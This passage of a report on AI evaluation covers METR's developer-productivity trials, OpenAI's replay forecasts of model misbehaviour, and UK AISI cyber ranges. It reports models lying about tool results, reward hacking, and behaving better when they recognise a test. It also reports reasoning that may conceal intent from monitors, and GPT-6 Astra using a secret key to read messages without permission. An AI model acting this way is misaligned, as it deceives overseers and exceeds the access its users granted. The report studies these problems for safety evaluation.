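The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half. The adjusted figure is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the agents' adjusted rate between about half and 70%.

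Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied with the model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for poor quality, so its acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code by this standard than the four Anthropic models, including the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

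The agents may still be capable of writing acceptable code, since each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. The reviews were also somewhat artificial because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The gap ranged from 18 to 43 points across projects, but a single maintainer judged all the patches in the project with the 43-point gap and may have been strict.

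An earlier review by METR's own staff covered 18 larger tasks, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance dropped substantially in the earlier review too.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models can now complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, provided the answers can be checked. It is less clear whether maintainers would accept these models' code. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the maintainer study.

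The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down their criteria for accepting a change. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part and concludes that maintainers would reject 86.6% of its changes. That conclusion applies only to problems chosen for their difficulty. Some evidence also comes from other office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of its employees.

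### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

Acceptable code may still take longer to produce with AI than without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, they could not inflate the results by splitting one job into several when they used AI.

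The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even afterwards, they believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Like the Nairobi study of AI Consult, the METR trial was close to an operational test with a comparison group. Staged tests had produced very different results. In one experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. The tasks also differed, and a small new program suits AI better than a million-line project that the developer already knows well. Developers in the METR trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

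The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the trial's main tool.

### How the comparison group was lost

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February:

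| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

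Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the total for the remaining seven falls from 70 hours to 60, and the measured saving is 14%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only makes the submitted tasks comparable with each other. The same bias arises when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

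Unfinished tasks can also make the submitted tasks unequal. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, the no-AI tasks they submit will be quicker on average than the ones they were assigned, and AI will again appear to save less time than it does.

Developers also increasingly ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long each task had taken.

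METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial's estimates are probably too low, but it cannot say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20% speed-up using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large one, compared with about 6% for METR's developers overall. That estimate still depends on guesses about tasks and people that the trial never observed.

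A safety study can lose its comparison group in the same way. To test whether an AI reviewer keeps insecure code out of a product, a company needs some teams to work without it. The company will struggle to find such teams once its engineers rely on the reviewer, so it should start the trial before then. Penda could keep a comparison group in Nairobi because it decided which clinical officers got AI Consult.

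### Designs that might replace it

METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or without it. This would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but even more of them might refuse to take part. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect.

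Another solution is to give everyone AI and compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI, and because they all did the same task, they couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI best. But this is a scenario test of a single task, and it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much time either saves compared with working by hand.

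Researchers can also recruit people who have not yet adopted the tool. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 such social scientists access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

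This design will also work only for a limited time as coding agents spread. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. Those who have not yet adopted them may have less to gain than early adopters. Even in the control group, 25% of members used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those who received Claude Code.

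*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare changes at early adopters of coding agents with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, which suggests that the extra code created a backlog in review. The method assumes that the two groups of firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, which would be false if, for instance, firms adopted agents just as they were about to expand.

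### Measures with no comparison group

Companies often count code. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This count supports the claim that much more code entered Anthropic's projects, but it does not show how much more useful work each person did or how much code they would have written in 2026 without AI.

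Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to bridge the gap with an economic model. If β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, and their code output has risen M times while their other work has not sped up, then:

increase in research output = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8. The formula treats every line as equally valuable, but AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be a factor of 4.4, and research output would rise by a factor of about 2.1. Engineers may also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the model and its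 conclusion.

Surveys give lower figures, depending on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easier but that matter less. Neither answer is a reliable measurement, since the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

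Records of what agents did are more detailed, but they have the same gap. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because transcripts, like production traffic, include only the work people chose to give the AI. For example, a researcher who spends four hours working with an agent at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, which is only 2.5 times the normal amount.

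METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power.

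## Replaying real conversations: OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour after release

The medical and coding studies did not measure the same AI product in the same way before release and in live use, so they could not show how well a pre-release test predicts what happens afterwards. OpenAI has made that comparison for ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replays real conversations through an unreleased model, estimates how often the model will misbehave, and checks the estimates after release.

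Ordinary safety tests cannot supply such estimates. One of OpenAI's usual benchmarks consists of "challenging prompts", real requests that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 19% of the prompts about harassment and 3.9% of those about sexual content. But in live use, disallowed sexual content was more common than disallowed harassment, at 89 replies per 100,000 compared with 56. The benchmark scores depend on how hard the chosen prompts are and do not measure how often users send such prompts.

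### How the replay works

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply, using software set up as much like the live product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
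4. For each kind on the list, OpenAI fixes the instructions for a grader, a language model that reads the new reply and decides whether it shows that misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders read replies from the live product, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

For example, suppose a user discussed a holiday with GPT-5.2 over several messages and then asked what the trip would cost. GPT-5.4 would receive the whole discussion, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and answer only the last question.

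Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine kinds of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software, so the results may not hold for those uses.

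The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, they made the replay more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the live results.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of 1.5 means the forecast was either 15 or 6.67. In a typical case, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies and later found a rate of 39.0, an error of 1.55.

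The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The second column is the live rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
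| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method can be useful, as in the first row, where lying about tools more than tripled and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it can also fail badly. OpenAI would have expected the behaviour in the last row to nearly disappear, and it became three times as common.

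A developer may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse than about its exact rate. Among the disallowed-content categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold in live use, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). With only 13 cases, the replay's true success rate could be as low as about 64%. The comparison also depends on whether ties count as errors. Three of the challenging prompts' six mistakes concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so they predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. The extremism prompts had become too easy to show differences between the models, which is the problem that Mansfield and Wayman's "Three Bears" rule was meant to prevent. When smaller changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts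 in 16.

Overall, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecast was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the other nine. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but not this comparison.

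OpenAI reasonably emphasises the categories with large changes because they matter most for a release decision, but it cannot know before release which categories those will be. Focusing on them also favours the replay over using the old rate as the forecast, because the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every category that changed by that much. The replay's own median error is 1.5-fold, so it could easily predict 50% growth in a problem that is not growing.

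Some of the error was a bias that affected both models. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2, the graders found harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies, although the live rate was 56.0. The low forecast for GPT-5.4 therefore says little about GPT-5.4. One could correct for this by multiplying the old live rate by the change between the two replays:

corrected forecast = 56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6) = 54.4

This is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. But of the nine disallowed-content forecasts with the necessary figures, the same correction would improve only four and make four slightly or considerably worse.

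The evidence that the replay beats the challenging prompts on rates is also modest. Williams and colleagues calculated how likely a result at least this good would be if neither method were better. For the forecasts registered in March, the only ones made wholly before release, the chance was 13%, too high to rule out luck. For the April forecasts it was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the rates from the challenging prompts. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

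### Errors from the replay software

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages or because the replay does not reproduce the live product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in live use, so any large difference in misbehaviour rates had to come from the replay software.

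Most of the largest errors did come from differences between the test setup and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected. The same model therefore had very different failure rates on the same conversations, depending on the software around it. A benchmark that tests only the model could not detect this difference.

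Live rates also change from week to week. In the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models during these periods, which could explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but a forecast for a two-week window may still be wrong for the following month.

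Tools make a faithful replay much harder. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools to read or edit files or contact other computers, and those files and computers will have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI also could not let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets.

The researchers instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. The second model could see the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared the real and simulated continuations of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of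 them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a good result, but it depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the imitations, so it may have missed faults that another model would detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later test in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been a better judge, or Astra's way of working may have differed more from the originals.

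### Recorded conversations from a live product

Deployment simulation combines features of technology and operational tests, so it does not fit any of the three kinds of biometric test. It resembles a technology test because OpenAI runs the software offline on recorded data and can give every candidate model the same conversations. But the data come from a live product, as in an operational test, and the replay includes much of the deployed pipeline.

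The closest biometric counterpart is the National Physical Laboratory's replay of video from police deployments. OpenAI's task is harder for two reasons. The laboratory knew which volunteers had passed the cameras, whereas OpenAI has to rely on graders for its ground truth. The model's earlier replies also affect the rest of a conversation, while face-recognition software has no effect on the faces it searches for.

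In a replay, users cannot react to the new replies, for example by getting angry at a rude answer from GPT-5.4 or following a good one with a more ambitious request. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That may be true for most categories, but some harms build up over a long conversation. The forecast for replies that encourage emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, and the live rate was 32.1. The lack of user reactions or faults in the replay software could explain this gap, and the published results do not show which mattered more.

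Users also change what they ask when a model improves. The replay still worked well between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that it might not work for a model that can do something entirely new, since nobody will have asked the old model to do it.

Checking the forecasts after release is the most valuable part of the method. OpenAI published both the forecasts and the live rates, including the 21-fold error, whereas the US Homeland Security laboratory gave no field error rates to compare with its staged tests. However, the live rates measure only how often the model gives bad replies and not the harm that follows, such as a user believing a fabricated fact or acting on it.

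### Failures that nobody had listed

A benchmark can only measure failures that somebody anticipated. "Calculator hacking", for example, would have been hard to anticipate. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers intended.

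When OpenAI later used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations, the automated audit found calculator hacking. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault, because the candidate model writes new responses to the ordinary requests in them. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran this audit, and it was fairly common, so this success does not show how many subtler failures the audit would miss.

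OpenAI also audited about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any failure that occurred at least ten times. A failure with a true rate of one in 35,000 would occur about 20 times on average in such a sample, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so they concluded that no new failure was that common. The calculation is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about the audit, which nobody has shown to be true. Failures much rarer than one in 35,000 would usually occur too few times in the sample to be found, however good the audit was.

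Users' reactions, which exist only in live use, offer another way to find unknown failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a study in which language models searched ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset as the conversation went on. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

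In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows and did not suggest a backup. The user ran it and lost everything. A grader given only the reply might have marked the code correct, because the request was ambiguous and the damage became clear only from the user's next message, which deployment simulation removes.

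A user's unhappiness is still only weak evidence of a violation. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of those with unhappy users would, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong in 96 out of 100. The search also misses users who are satisfied with a bad answer. A ChatGPT user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, just as some of the Nairobi patients may have been content with inappropriate medicines. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users had apparently not noticed, but only in conversations where the user's mood had already worsened.

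### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in live use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of the requests it treats as real and on none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 99% of a benchmark's questions as tests, its failure rate on the benchmark will be 0.02%. If it treats 5% of live requests as tests, its failure rate in live use will be 1.9%, or 95 times as high. A larger benchmark would measure the 0.02% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 1.9%.

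Fingerprint tests do not have this problem, because matching software calculates the same similarity between two prints whether they come from NIST or from a border post. People can change how they behave in a test, as one participant at Sandia did, but their behaviour no longer matters once the testers have recorded the prints. Recording the questions does not help with AI, because the model itself might behave differently in a test.

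Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also used two monitors to check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies, one for statements that the conversation was a test of the model's alignment and the other for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model will be graded or watched.

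| Measure | Live conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The model seems to have recognised the traditional tests mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the 5% of live conversations that it called tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. All three rates were slightly lower in the replay than in live use. A reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises, such as a changed file, can make a model suspect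 a test even in real use.

The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about being tested when it wrote its reply. GPT-5.2 recognised every coding problem from SWE-bench as a test, but its reasoning on those problems never mentioned being tested for alignment. A test of coding skill may therefore be valid even if it is easy to recognise, but an easily recognised test of honesty is more doubtful.

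Recognising a test may affect how a model behaves. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, o3, sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test, and that such statements influenced how often it misbehaved. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested might stop when it believes nobody is watching. Reading the model's reasoning may also no longer reveal the problem. In one test, metagaming fell from 55% of o3's samples to 3% in later training, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to under 1%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down what it was considering.

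The newest results are less reassuring than those for GPT-5.2. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but those came from a mixture of models, so the figures are not directly comparable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples in staged tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not strong evidence about Astra's alignment.

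### How far the graders can be trusted

All of these forecasts predict what a grader will flag, and graders make mistakes. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI checked a low score for hateful content among its challenging prompts and found that it was caused by requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

Such grading mistakes matter more when misbehaviour is rare, as with false alerts from police cameras. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 replies are harmful, and that a grader catches 80% of these but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It will flag 18 replies, 10 of them wrongly. If a new model halves the real rate to five, the grader will flag 14, so the rate will seem to have fallen by 22% rather than 50%. The forecast and the live count would still agree, because the same grader produced both, so a successful forecast does not show that the grader is right.

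The grader also needs to see the model's reasoning to identify some kinds of misalignment. OpenAI counts a statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model had evidence the statement was false. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the grader will find fewer fabrications even if the model is no more honest.

This may have affected the results for GPT-6 Astra. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In one of Astra's flagged cases, an employee asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took the service's secret key and used it to read messages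 without asking.

But the monitor judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall may therefore come from shorter or less revealing reasoning. Astra is probably still better behaved than Sol, because it also did better on several tests of its actions, but the replay does not show how much better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter account for a wider audience, presents the halving as evidence of better alignment without mentioning Astra's higher evaluation awareness.

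### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI could have carried out this study, because no one else has the conversations. In NIST's tests an independent agency holds the data, whereas here OpenAI supplies the model, the conversations, the graders and the count of what happened after release.

Registering the forecasts in advance lets outsiders see whether OpenAI changed them, but outsiders still cannot check the outcomes. During their analysis, Williams and colleagues noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's live rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake, which nobody outside the company could have found, made their method look better than it was. They corrected it and disclosed it.

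OpenAI has good reason to keep users' conversations private, so it tested whether public ones could replace them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the rates in OpenAI's live traffic.

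Forecasts based on public conversations from WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Replaying the WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in live use. But individual forecasts could be much further off, and covering 95% of them would mean allowing for errors of up to about 11-fold.

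Forecasts based on WildChat were worst for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of the sampled ones are just a single greeting. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study. That difference could be due to chance, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

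An outside group could also use WildChat to compare different companies' models, since the companies cannot share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

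Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public collections of this kind against their private data. Newer collections would need to include long tasks that use tools, and contributors would have to agree to have their conversations published. The people who agree may differ from those who do not, just as volunteers for biometric tests differ from people who refuse. An independent tester with access to a company's internal data, like the access METR had at Anthropic, could measure that difference directly.

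## Cyberattack tests and rare harms, where no field trial can be run

OpenAI's replays measure how a model behaves with ordinary users, and the early biometric tests had the same focus. Mansfield and Wayman confined their guidance to error rates and speed. They listed seven other kinds of testing they had left out, including vulnerability and security, and called them "possibly more important". A lock that turned away 999 of 1,000 strangers in their tests could still open for anyone who held up a photograph of an employee.

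### Biometric tests against fakes

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric system by showing it a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. ISO and IEC later published a separate standard for testing defences against such attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its two main error rates are the share of fakes that the software accepts as real and the share of genuine users that it flags as fakes. Some researchers also report the average of the two, which *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) lists beside them. The average is a poor guide for a buyer because a product that accepts 20% of fakes and flags no genuine users has the same average, 10%, as one that accepts no fakes and flags 20% of genuine users.

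Under the standard, testers report the acceptance rate separately for each type of fake. Suppose they make 100 attempts each with photographs, screens and masks, and the software accepts none of the photographs or screens but 45 of the masks. The average acceptance rate is 15%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will use a mask and succeed 45% of the time. Testing two more types of fake that the software always rejects would lower the average to 9% without making the product any safer.

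Averages make more sense for ordinary errors, because testers can weight each situation by how often it occurs. An attacker chooses the situation, so the highest rate is more informative. Even that rate covers only the attacks that the testers tried. SAIC lists digital injection attacks among the newer threats to identity checks by phone. These bypass the camera and feed a false image into the software, so a test with photographs and masks would not show whether a product can stop them.

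The rate at which products wrongly flag genuine users as attacks also affects security. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone and ran nine commercial products on the pictures. The vendors had set their products to flag about 1% of genuine users. A product passed if it flagged fewer than 3% on every phone.

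| Light | Who controlled the camera | Products that passed | Estimated rate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light | The volunteer, guided by staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Equally bright light | The app, with no staff help | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Dim light | The volunteer, guided by staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Four of the eight products that failed in dim light came fairly close to passing, with rates of 5% to 7% on their worst phone. Another flagged no genuine users in office light but 66% in dim light on one phone. The effect of automatic capture is less certain than it appears in the table, because the colour and direction of the light also differed from the office-light test.

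Howard and colleagues did not test the products with fakes, so their results do not show how many would have got through. But they point out that nearly all users of such a system are genuine, so its owner will hear mostly about wrongly flagged users and may loosen the settings, which lets more fakes through in good light as well as bad. An AI company whose filter blocks many harmless chemistry questions has the same reason to loosen it.

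### The UK institute's simulated company network

In cyberattack tests, the AI model is the attacker rather than the target. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help.

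*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, with protections such as a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

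In AISI's earlier ranges, experts had arranged weaknesses into a chain for the model to find. Zero Energy had no such chain, so the models had to form and test hypotheses about how the defences worked, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
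| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a much shorter time than the median and may refer to the fastest run.

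Models have improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

### What the network test establishes

Under the biometric definitions, this was a scenario test in a simulated environment. It showed that the two Astra models can break into a well-protected network by themselves, which one success would have been enough to show. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs also put its true success rate on this network above about 78%, by the calculation behind the rule of 3. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they provide a sample of only one for estimating how many other networks the model could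 break into.

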